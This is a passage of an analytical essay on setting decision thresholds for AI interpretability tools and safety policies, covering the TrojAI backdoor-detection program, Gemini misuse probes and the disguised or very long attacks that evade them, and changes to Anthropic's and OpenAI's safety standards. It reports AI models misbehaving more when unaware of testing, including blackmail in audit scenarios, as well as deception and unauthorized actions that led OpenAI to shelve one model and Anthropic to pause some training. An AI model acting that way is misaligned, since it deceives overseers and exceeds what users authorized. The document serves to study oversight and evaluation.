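The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a program with much stricter measurement, called TrojAI. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes an effort to detect trojans in finished AI models without controlling how they were trained. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden flaw that someone plants in a model. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, such as a pattern in an image, and then does what the attacker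 wants.

IARPA announced the program in February 2019 and began it in 2020. Research teams built the detectors. Separate groups at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other institutions created models with and without trojans and tested the detectors on models that the research teams couldn't see. The results went on a public leaderboard. The testers knew which models had trojans and had no detector of their own to defend, which solved two problems that interpretability teams face when they work alone.

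A team can still overfit to a hidden test set if it submits often enough to adjust its detector to the scores it gets back. The report devotes a section to detectors that overfit. The program ran repeated rounds covering image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and other systems, which made it easier to notice when a detector had learned the quirks of one test.

Two approaches to detecting trojans stood out. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a trojan become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It needs much more computation but was arguably more successful in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger.

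Success in one area often didn't carry over to another. A detector that worked on image models might fail on language models, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it. In an interpretability program, passing a gate on one kind of model should therefore permit further work only on that kind. An average across domains could hide a complete failure in the one that matters.

The testers also had trouble with their labels for which models were clean. Models can develop weaknesses without an attacker, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass, and someone could exploit these "natural trojans" in much the same way as planted ones. If such a model is labelled clean, a detector that flags it would presumably be marked wrong despite finding a real flaw, and could then fail a gate with a strict limit on false alarms. The proposed test of Amodei's goal would have the same problem,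 so its judges would need to examine each apparent false alarm before counting it.

### A second phase with harder problems

IARPA extended the program in 2022. The second phase applied detection to more kinds of AI and added mitigation, or removing a trojan while keeping the model accurate. The program moved from finding a problem to changing the model, much like an interpretability team moving from reading to steering.

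Reese and colleagues attribute the extension to what the agency wanted to add. Their history of the program doesn't mention a score that detectors had to reach before mitigation work could begin. The report's executive summary also gives no numerical targets or detection rates, so readers can learn from it which approaches did best but not whether the best was good enough. A leaderboard has the same limitation, because some detector always ranks first even if all of them are too weak to use.

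The mitigation methods could reduce the threat, but defenders couldn't be certain that a model was clean afterward, and the report calls complete removal an unsolved problem. It describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because attackers can use abstract ideas or the context of a conversation as triggers.

Few people could have written a good gate for work on large language models in 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2 the same month that IARPA announced TrojAI, and the program's work on large language models only became possible in 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers. The program could have fully met a detection target set for image classifiers at the start without learning anything about the systems that people now worry about most. Fixed rounds that introduced new kinds of model handled this better than a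 single final target would have.

The table compares the three cases on each part of a gate. For DeepMind, it covers the decision on sparse autoencoders but not the later time limits.

| Part | DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | Anthropic's 2027 goal | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are they useful enough to justify the investment? | Can interpretability detect most model problems? | Can a detector find a hidden trojan? |
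| Measurement | Accuracy of rebuilt activations, then practical tasks | None named | Detection scores on hidden models |
| Threshold | None, only a predicted direction | "Reliably" and "most" | None in the report's summary |
| Deadline | None given | 2027 | Set by successive rounds |
| Decider | The team itself | None named | Separate teams scored the detectors, and IARPA ran the program |
| Outcome | Lower priority | Still open | Extended in 2022, now finished |

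IARPA could have linked its scores to its decisions with almost no extra work. Before each round, it could have stated that mitigation work on a given kind of model would begin once the best detector met a threshold, for example catching 80% of trojans with false alarms on no more than 5% of clean models. If detectors fell short, the agency could still have funded mitigation, since a defense that cleans every model can be applied without first identifying which ones contain trojans. But it would have had to give that reason openly, and the teams would have known which decision their next result would inform.

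## What must a tool achieve before deployment, and have such thresholds held?

An interpretability tool that monitors a released model may have to check millions of inputs a day, nearly all of them harmless, so error rates that look good in an experiment can be far too high in deployment.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of the harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million inputs, 100 are harmful, and the probe catches 90 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. The share of alarms that are right is

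90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

For half of the alarms to be right, the probe could flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless inputs.

This would be an excellent probe in an experiment. Its AUROC is about 0.995 if the scores of harmful and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80, which is enough for the reading gate in the running example, would catch only about 13% of harmful inputs at the same false alarm rate. AUROC averages over every alarm setting, including settings that would flag half of all traffic. A deployment gate should instead fix the false alarm rate the team can tolerate and state what share of harmful inputs the probe must catch at that rate.

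Testing such a gate takes a lot of data. If a probe raised no false alarms on 400 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 in 11,000, the team would need about 33,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm blocks a user, 9,999 false ones per million inputs would be far too many. If an alarm only sends the input to a slower and better classifier, that classifier has to process about 1% of the traffic, which may be practical. A second check with the same error rates would leave 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a harmless question about hacking could easily trigger both.

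### Google's probes for Gemini

Google uses probes to detect people who try to use its Gemini models for cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. To decide what score should trigger an alarm, they minimized a weighted error on a separate set of prompts:

50 × (false alarm rate on ordinary prompts) + 5 × (share of attacks missed)

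The weights seem to treat a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed attack. But they apply to rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the formula treats one missed attack as being as bad as

(5/50) × 9,999 ≈ 1,000

false alarms. If attacks are ten times as common, the figure falls to about 100. A team that takes its weights from the loss rule therefore also needs an estimate of how common attacks are.

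Kramár and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of input they had not used to train them or set the alarm. The table shows results for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when asked to classify prompts.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed |
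|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% |

On short prompts, the attention probe raised fewer false alarms than the selected probe and missed only slightly more attacks, so a gate that used only short prompts would have passed it. On prompts that can run to about a million tokens, it missed 88% of attacks. Another design caught every very long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts largely solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost. The selected probe needed only short prompts for training. It averages the signal over short stretches of text and takes the highest average, so a long prompt doesn't dilute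 the signal from a brief attack.

Gemini 2.5 Pro created the attacks in the last column by rewriting ordinary attack prompts as natural parts of a story. The selected probe missed 42% of them. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defense.

The main advantage of a probe is its low cost. It reuses activations that the model computes anyway, which made it more than 10,000 times cheaper than asking a language model to classify each prompt. Google's researchers also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and Flash only for prompts with scores in between. One version had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

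The paper's main text reports that the selected probe was nearly as accurate as a classifier that needs far more compute, but it doesn't name an error rate that a probe had to reach before Google would deploy it. A probe that is one of several defenses may only need to catch some extra attacks while adding almost no compute. That standard wouldn't be enough if the probe were the only defense, and Lindsey says that Anthropic's own monitors aren't yet ready for that role.

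Later work has not removed the need to test each deployment separately. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) leaves open whether its probes would transfer to other deployed systems and whether they would catch a model that deliberately tries to evade them. A language model labeled the text, and the researchers trained and evaluated the probes only on the stretches it labeled. If the unlabeled stretches were the hard cases, the probes' error rates would be higher in use than in the test.

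A tool can also pass its gate and then do nothing because nobody has switched it on. One commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its use of classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appears to describe the same lapse. Like the detector in Xun's study that never fired, these filters could have been perfectly accurate and still caught nothing. A deployment gate needs a continuing check, such as sending a known harmful prompt through each product every day and confirming that the tool flags it.

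### Steering in a release decision

The test-awareness team wants to use steering to help decide whether a model is safe to release. The closest real case is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised its misbehavior rate from 0% to about 8%. Anthropic released the model in September 2025.

It isn't clear which rate should count. The 0% rate comes from a model that can tell it is being tested, so it may be a poor guide to how the model treats customers. The 8% rate comes from a model with steering switched on, which Anthropic doesn't ship. That rate is the better guide if the steering removed only the model's awareness of the test, but part of it is an artifact if the steering also damaged the model's judgment. Someone could therefore cite the 0% to defend releasing the model, or the 8% to defend delaying it.

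To fix a rule beforehand, the team would have had to choose between them and specify how to rule out an artifact. The team could check for one by steering with random directions of equal size. If those raised misbehavior to 6%, damage to the model would explain most of the increase. As a positive control, the team could train a model to misbehave only when it doesn't detect a test. Suppressing test awareness should make that model misbehave more often. If it doesn't, a low rate in the real model isn't reassuring.

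The rule would also need a threshold that accounts for severity, since an 8% failure rate could mean flattering a user or blackmailing someone in one test out of twelve. It might allow no blackmail and compare milder failures with those of the previous model under the same steering. The number of tests also matters. With 100 scenarios, 8 failures are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and even no failures would be consistent with a rate of 3%.

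The hardest part of the plan is probably deciding what to do if the model fails. The natural response is to train it further and test it again, but repeating this until the steered model passes may teach the model to behave well only in scenarios like those in the test. The plan would have to set aside fresh scenarios for each retest and limit the number of retests. It should also specify who can release the model if it keeps failing when steered, and with what restrictions.

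### Anthropic's scaling policy

Companies have also set thresholds for whole models, and these have a longer public record than any gate for an interpretability tool. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

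Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated history of the revisions. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months. It argued that a tight deadline leads to rushed, lower-quality testing, which is plausible because the team had spent the extra days improving its tests. Even so, the extension was far longer than a three-day delay would have required.

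Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic called the change minor, but it took effect in the same month that the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, so the standard became easier to meet just as Anthropic first had to meet it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of also dropping an early commitment about the next level, ASL-4. The publication later clarified that Anthropic had discussed this change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its history page, though the page didn't highlight it.

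In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company recommends for the industry from what it will do itself, and no longer commits Anthropic to pause on its own whenever safeguards fall short. Instead, the company promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments, and the company had warned in it that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that more than two years of experience had revealed benefits and shortcomings, and that the new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

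Outside reactions were divided. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He argued that under the new policy, Anthropic promises to make a good argument for each release but also decides what counts as one.

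Both reactions can be correct. A threshold that a company would ignore gives outsiders false confidence, so removing it makes the policy more accurate. But without the threshold, a bad result alone no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. The policy still commits the company to delay development, but only if it judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant and believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but did not specify what would cause a pause.

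A later change to the threshold for biological and chemical weapons is harder to defend as a clarification. For the more serious category of weapons, the threshold previously covered AI that can "significantly help" people who want to build them. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its models may give such people significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. By the company's own description, its models might therefore have met the old one. The new wording may still be better, because "significantly help" could describe a good textbook. Anthropic could have shown this by publishing the verdict under both wordings.

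The commentator Zvi was more positive about the August report as a whole, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming. Critics could identify the changed verdict only because the company had published both wordings and its assessment of the models.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its history is the clearest example of how much depends on a threshold's wording.

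In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it would have if the model had reached the level.

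Two weeks later, the rewritten policy changed the threshold to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic replaced the old threshold just as it was becoming hard to deny that it had been crossed. However, the company had already written the report, and so had accepted the main consequence of crossing the old threshold.

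Readers pointed out that the new phrase could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve or that it doubles the productivity of researchers. On April 2, Anthropic said it meant only the first, and that the clarification didn't significantly change the policy.

AI could cross the threshold much earlier on one reading than on the other. Suppose, for example, that researchers' work and computing power contribute equally to progress, so that the rate of progress grows with the square root of each. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. For progress to double, researchers would have to become four times as productive.

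METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, criticized how Anthropic had assessed this risk in its first risk report, in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) argues that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. People who use AI all day often misjudge how much faster it makes them, and METR warned against relying on surveys in this area because its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

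By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's products. According to The Next Web's account of the August risk report, the company said its research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests could no longer detect improvement because the models had reached the top of the scale, so the company had no working way to measure progress against its numerical threshold. In a November review, METR said the August report had understated the acceleration.

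METR also made its own estimate with access to internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This result doesn't settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because it covers only well-specified tasks and uses a more recent baseline than 2018–2024.

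Around the same time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the documents. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. On November 10, it said in a second amendment that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

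As Zinner says, both statements can be true, since the system card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole. The policy also allows for this, because the threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. Including expectations can trigger safeguards before the danger arrives, which helps when the best tests have stopped working. But expectations are easy to adjust, so the company could probably have used the same wording to justify declaring the threshold met in August or not until the following year.

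### What followed

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company moved the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen safety and security. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also described a delay in training, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases.

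CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He sets a date and allows for a no-go, but doesn't specify in that statement what would satisfy the company. Anthropic had been more definite in a pause it disclosed around the beginning of September. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks. Each team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its usual job. Such criteria work as a gate if someone writes them down before the teams move.

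Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model in research to improve the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too short to make a difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

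The waiting period is easy to verify inside the company, and Anthropic calls it an experiment and a small first step, but the rule includes no test. It wouldn't extend the wait if researchers found something worrying, and the wait would end on schedule even if they hadn't looked. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment would mean more if he had described what evidence would convince the company.

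### A public archive of dated goals

Anthropic handles its safety goals differently from its thresholds. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates, and the company archives each goal after completing or substantially changing it. The archive, *Previous goals* (2026), preserves each goal's original wording so that anyone can compare it with the result. The table shows the status, as of October 19, 2026, of five goals set on February 19.

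| Goal | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complete an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Completed on March 29 |
| Select and begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | July 1, 2026 | Completed by July 8 |
| Carry out systematic alignment assessments and oversight of training data | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19 |
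| Find ways around its own safeguards as well as outside hackers can | January 1, 2027 | Completed on October 6 |

The last goal comes closest to a proper gate. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The company promised an internal method that would match or exceed what all these outsiders can do together, at least for classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. It would judge success by whether its internal findings, taken together, were more substantial than theirs.

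To check this, Anthropic compared an automated system with the results of competitions it ran between April 20 and September 11. Across 8 questions and 3 generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while people had weeks or months. The comparison was demanding because it used the best human submission each time, not the average one. The competitions also came after Anthropic set the goal, so it couldn't have designed the goal around their results.

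But Anthropic's original goal didn't specify the number of questions, the required margin, or who would judge the result. Anthropic judged it itself, and tested only biological weapons classifiers, although the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. Because the system won 24 out of 24, an outside judge would probably have reached the same verdict on what Anthropic tested. If it had won only 14, the missing details would have mattered a great deal.

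The data retention goal had a good plan for what would happen if it was missed. Anthropic committed to either publishing a new goal within six weeks of the report or announcing that it wouldn't. On May 5, within the limit, it announced that it wouldn't, because it thought its internal processes would push the work forward without another deadline. The security projects kept less closely to their plan. Ten days before a follow-up deadline of May 15, the company moved the deadline to September 30 to put the staff on other security work. It then reported having "broadly achieved" the goal, but disclosed that it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan.

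Anthropic retired the alignment goal that called for interpretability to add something beyond behavioral tests 18 days after its target date. The company reported that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Dropping such a check can be sensible, but a team should first confirm that the check would catch a planted problem. Anthropic said it was reconsidering which goals are most useful for alignment.

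Anthropic (2026) says in the roadmap that it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. Whether it has done so with the alignment goal depends on what replaces that goal. Zvi rightly criticizes these for being "public goals" and not commitments, so missing one has no consequence beyond embarrassment. The archive makes that embarrassment possible because it records the late goal as precisely as the one that was met early.

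The roadmap also lists what Anthropic expected to have in place by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research, which it thought plausible by early 2027. The list included automated investigations of attacks, close monitoring of its own AI development and consistent alignment audits. When the company declared on November 10 that its research threshold had been met, its target date for the first two was January 1, 2027, and it had retired the goal that covered the audits. Anthropic had promised to finish only most of the list, and it based its declaration on expected progress. Even so, linking the threshold to named goals would have made clear whether the company had to finish them first.

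### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a model that failed a company's standard. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within the tasks users had authorized.

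Stopping so close to a planned release is expensive, so this gate plainly had some force. But outsiders cannot tell whether it was set in advance, because the report gives no score, margin or date for the standard. In August, OpenAI had paused some work and announced that it was rewriting a safety document that mostly dated from 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI may therefore have been revising its standards already knowing how its newest models behaved.

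If it did, it seems to have made them stricter. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said more demanding requirements were slowing its releases. Raising a standard after seeing bad results doesn't carry the same danger as lowering it, since the likely mistake is holding back a model that was safe enough. It can still mislead people about the next model if they assume the new standard will stay in place when a release is running late.

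In August, Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks after Axios published that response, news came out that Anthropic had paused some training because Claude had taken unauthorized actions.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have fixed the problems that held back GPT-6.1. To show this, OpenAI would have to publish both models' results on the same alignment tests, the pass mark that GPT-6.1 missed, and the date it set that mark.

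## When is it right to change a gate, or to have none?

Some of the changes Anthropic and OpenAI made to their thresholds may have been improvements. A team that can never change a gate will sometimes have to follow a bad one. Some critics think research goes better with no gates.

### Discoveries that nobody planned

Critics of Google DeepMind's two-week time limits argue that open-ended curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that researchers can rarely say in advance what they will be good for. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world. Potts (2025) makes a similar point about whole fields in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, noting that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption used it, and that many researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end.

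The DeepMind team concedes that the critics might be right, and thinks some of the field should work this way. But Potts lists only fields that succeeded, so the list can't show what share of obscure fields ever matter. Potts also recommends judging interpretability claim by claim instead of dismissing the whole area, and a gate on a single method is one way to do that. Potts would assess a model's risk today mainly by testing its behavior, while investing in interpretability for the long term. A laboratory can likewise be patient with research while being strict about deployment.

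Researchers may not know at first what to measure, which is a harder problem, but sometimes they can postpone the choice. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, describes a trial of two lipid-lowering treatments in heart bypass patients. It began without a primary outcome because the final artery scans wouldn't exist for five years, and the investigators chose one while they waited. Evans doesn't recommend this in general, but in this trial the results couldn't have influenced the choice. For very large trials, Evans suggests using the first part to choose an outcome and only the second part to test it. An interpretability team can do the same with far fewer resources, by choosing a measure on discovery prompts and testing it on held-out prompts.

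### Weak theories and tempting metrics

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues argue that a test is only as informative as the link between its statistics and the theory behind them, so better statistics do little to improve the theory when that link is weak. The test-awareness team could register a threshold, pass it on fresh prompts, and still have built a detector of exam-like wording, because nobody has a precise theory of test awareness in models. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) add that a false result can be reproducible, because an analysis with a built-in flaw may give the same wrong answer every time.

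There is some evidence that preregistration alone changes little. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't. The preregistered studies had neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects, though they more often included a power analysis, which estimates how likely a study is to detect an effect.

A gate can't supply a missing theory, but setting one can help a team notice that the theory is missing. When the team tries to write down which result would count against its idea, it may find that none would. For the test-awareness probe, the remedy is a better comparison, such as exam-style questions from real users, rather than a stricter threshold.

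A fixed metric also encourages people to improve the metric instead of what it stands for, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. Held-out data wouldn't expose this flaw if they contained the same kind of admission. The gate needs a different kind of test that the developers haven't worked with, and the team using the gate should replace its tests from time to time, as the TrojAI program did.

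Public predictions might increase bias. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one argues that researchers who make a public prediction will feel they have to defend it. The research on escalation makes this plausible. A team can reduce the pressure by registering what it would conclude from each outcome, as Xun did, without saying which outcome it expects.

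### When is it reasonable to rescue a failing idea?

A young method may fail a test that a mature version would pass. In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to decide whether such an idea deserves more time. He judged research programs, which are series of theories that share a central idea. When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the central idea and change something around it. Lakatos called a program progressive if these changes predict something new and at least some of the new predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures.

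In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune within about one degree of the predicted position. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. Both attempts to save the theory were worth making because each gave astronomers something to look for.

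There are two possible explanations for why steering failed on Phi-4. One is that Phi-4 is an unusual model, which would excuse the failure but predict nothing. The other is that the wrong sign had too large a lead, which implies that steering should also fail in other models when the lead is that large. This second explanation was worth testing, but steering worked on Qwen's integration errors despite such a lead, so the explanation is wrong, at least in this simple form.

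Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating research program, and allowed scientists to stay with one if they were open about its record. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, no one would ever have to stop. A gate can set that limit. A team that fails the gate might be allowed one rescue attempt, provided it writes down a new prediction and tests it by a set date.

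Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues for a different standard, the severe test, in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on the blog Error Statistics. A claim passes a severe test only if it would very probably have done worse had it been false. A new prediction that comes true may not meet this standard, because a vague prediction can come true even if the theory is wrong.

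But Mayo doesn't insist that the prediction come first. After someone dented Mayo's 1976 Camaro, Mayo looked for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. The dent both suggested the hypothesis and tested it. The test was severe because almost nothing else could have left that shape.

Evans mentions a medical trial that raises the same issue, the Physicians' Health Study, which stopped testing aspirin early because it seemed unlikely to show a reduction in deaths, its primary outcome. There were 139 heart attacks in the aspirin group and 239 in the placebo group, with a p-value below 0.00001, but the US drug regulator didn't approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks because they weren't the primary outcome. Even if the difference in heart attacks had been the best of 480 comparisons, the chance of getting such a result by luck would have been below 480 × 0.00001, or about 0.5%. By Mayo's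 standard, this is good evidence that aspirin prevented heart attacks, even though the trial wasn't designed to find that result. The results that teams use to justify continuing after a failed gate are usually much weaker.

The two standards suit different decisions. A promising new prediction can justify another month of work on a method that failed its gate, but the method should pass a severe test before anyone relies on it.

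### Five questions about an amendment

Willroth and Atherton (2024) note that researchers often have legitimate reasons for departing from a registered plan. According to Evans, a change to a trial's outcome is most credible when the trial's own data played no part in the decision. A team can use five questions to tell a legitimate amendment from goalpost moving:

1. Did the team make the change before anyone involved had seen the data it applies to?
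2. Would the reason for the change still hold if the result had gone the other way?
3. Does the team still report the verdict under the old rule?
4. Did someone with no stake in the result approve the change?
5. Will the team test the new rule on fresh data?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the amendment is mostly ordinary planning, and the data still to come count as fresh. If the answer is no, whether the method can pass depends on the fifth question, except in rare cases as clear as the dented car. The answer to the third question should always be yes, because meeting it takes one sentence and lets readers judge the rest.

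The first question is harder to answer than it seems because, as Evans warns, investigators can form an impression of the results without any formal analysis, for instance by watching their own patients improve. A researcher can form the same kind of impression by reading a dozen steered outputs.

The heart drug trial CAPRICORN shows that a fair amendment can turn a pass into a failure. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* describes how the trial's steering committee changed the primary outcome partway through, after fewer patients had died overall than expected. The new outcome combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart problems. The trial could still succeed on deaths alone, but only with a p-value of 0.005 instead of 0.05. The low overall death rate was a reason to change the plan regardless of which treatment was doing better. In the final results,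 the combined outcome showed no significant benefit. Deaths fell from 15% to 12% with a p-value of 0.03, which would have passed the original rule but failed the new one. The investigators reported all of this, and a current guideline, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, uses their explanation of the change as a model.

The ISCHEMIA trial, which compared treatments for heart disease, was less open about changing its primary outcome. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* criticizes it for adding three components to that outcome 11 months before the trial was due to end. The 2012 protocol did allow an independent panel to change the outcome if events were rarer than expected, but outsiders couldn't check this until the full protocol appeared on the public registry a month after the change. The critics would have preferred a longer follow-up, which would have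 kept the original question. The trial found no significant difference between the treatments on either version of the outcome.

Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy* that even well-meant amendments undermine a registered plan. Suppose a researcher plans one statistical test but would switch to another if the data violated its assumptions. If the researcher repeated the study many times, some samples would lead to the first test, some to the second, and others to tests nobody has thought of yet. The chance of at least one false positive rises with each extra test, but the number of extra tests is unknown. Rubin concludes that readers can learn no more about the error rate from a plan that permits such changes than from no plan.

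Lakens argued in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) that a deviation can make a test more severe as well as less, and can make its conclusion more valid. Correcting an error in the plan is an obvious example. Rubin is right that the error rate becomes hard to calculate after a deviation, but the problem is much smaller if the team runs the amended test once on fresh data and allows no further changes, because it can then count its attempts and calculate the error rate.

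### A probe that scores 0.87

Suppose the test-awareness team wants to use its probe for something more demanding and registers an AUROC threshold of 0.90. It tests the probe on 200 prompts from safety tests and 200 from ordinary use, and the probe scores 0.87. A team member then looks through the prompts the probe ranked worst. Several of the "ordinary" ones came from people trying out the model by pasting in benchmark questions, so their labels appear wrong.

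Someone suggests lowering the threshold to 0.85 because the bad labels held the score down. Nobody would have suggested this if the probe had scored 0.92, so the change fails the second question. It also fails the first and the fifth, since the team has seen the score and would apply the new threshold to the same data.

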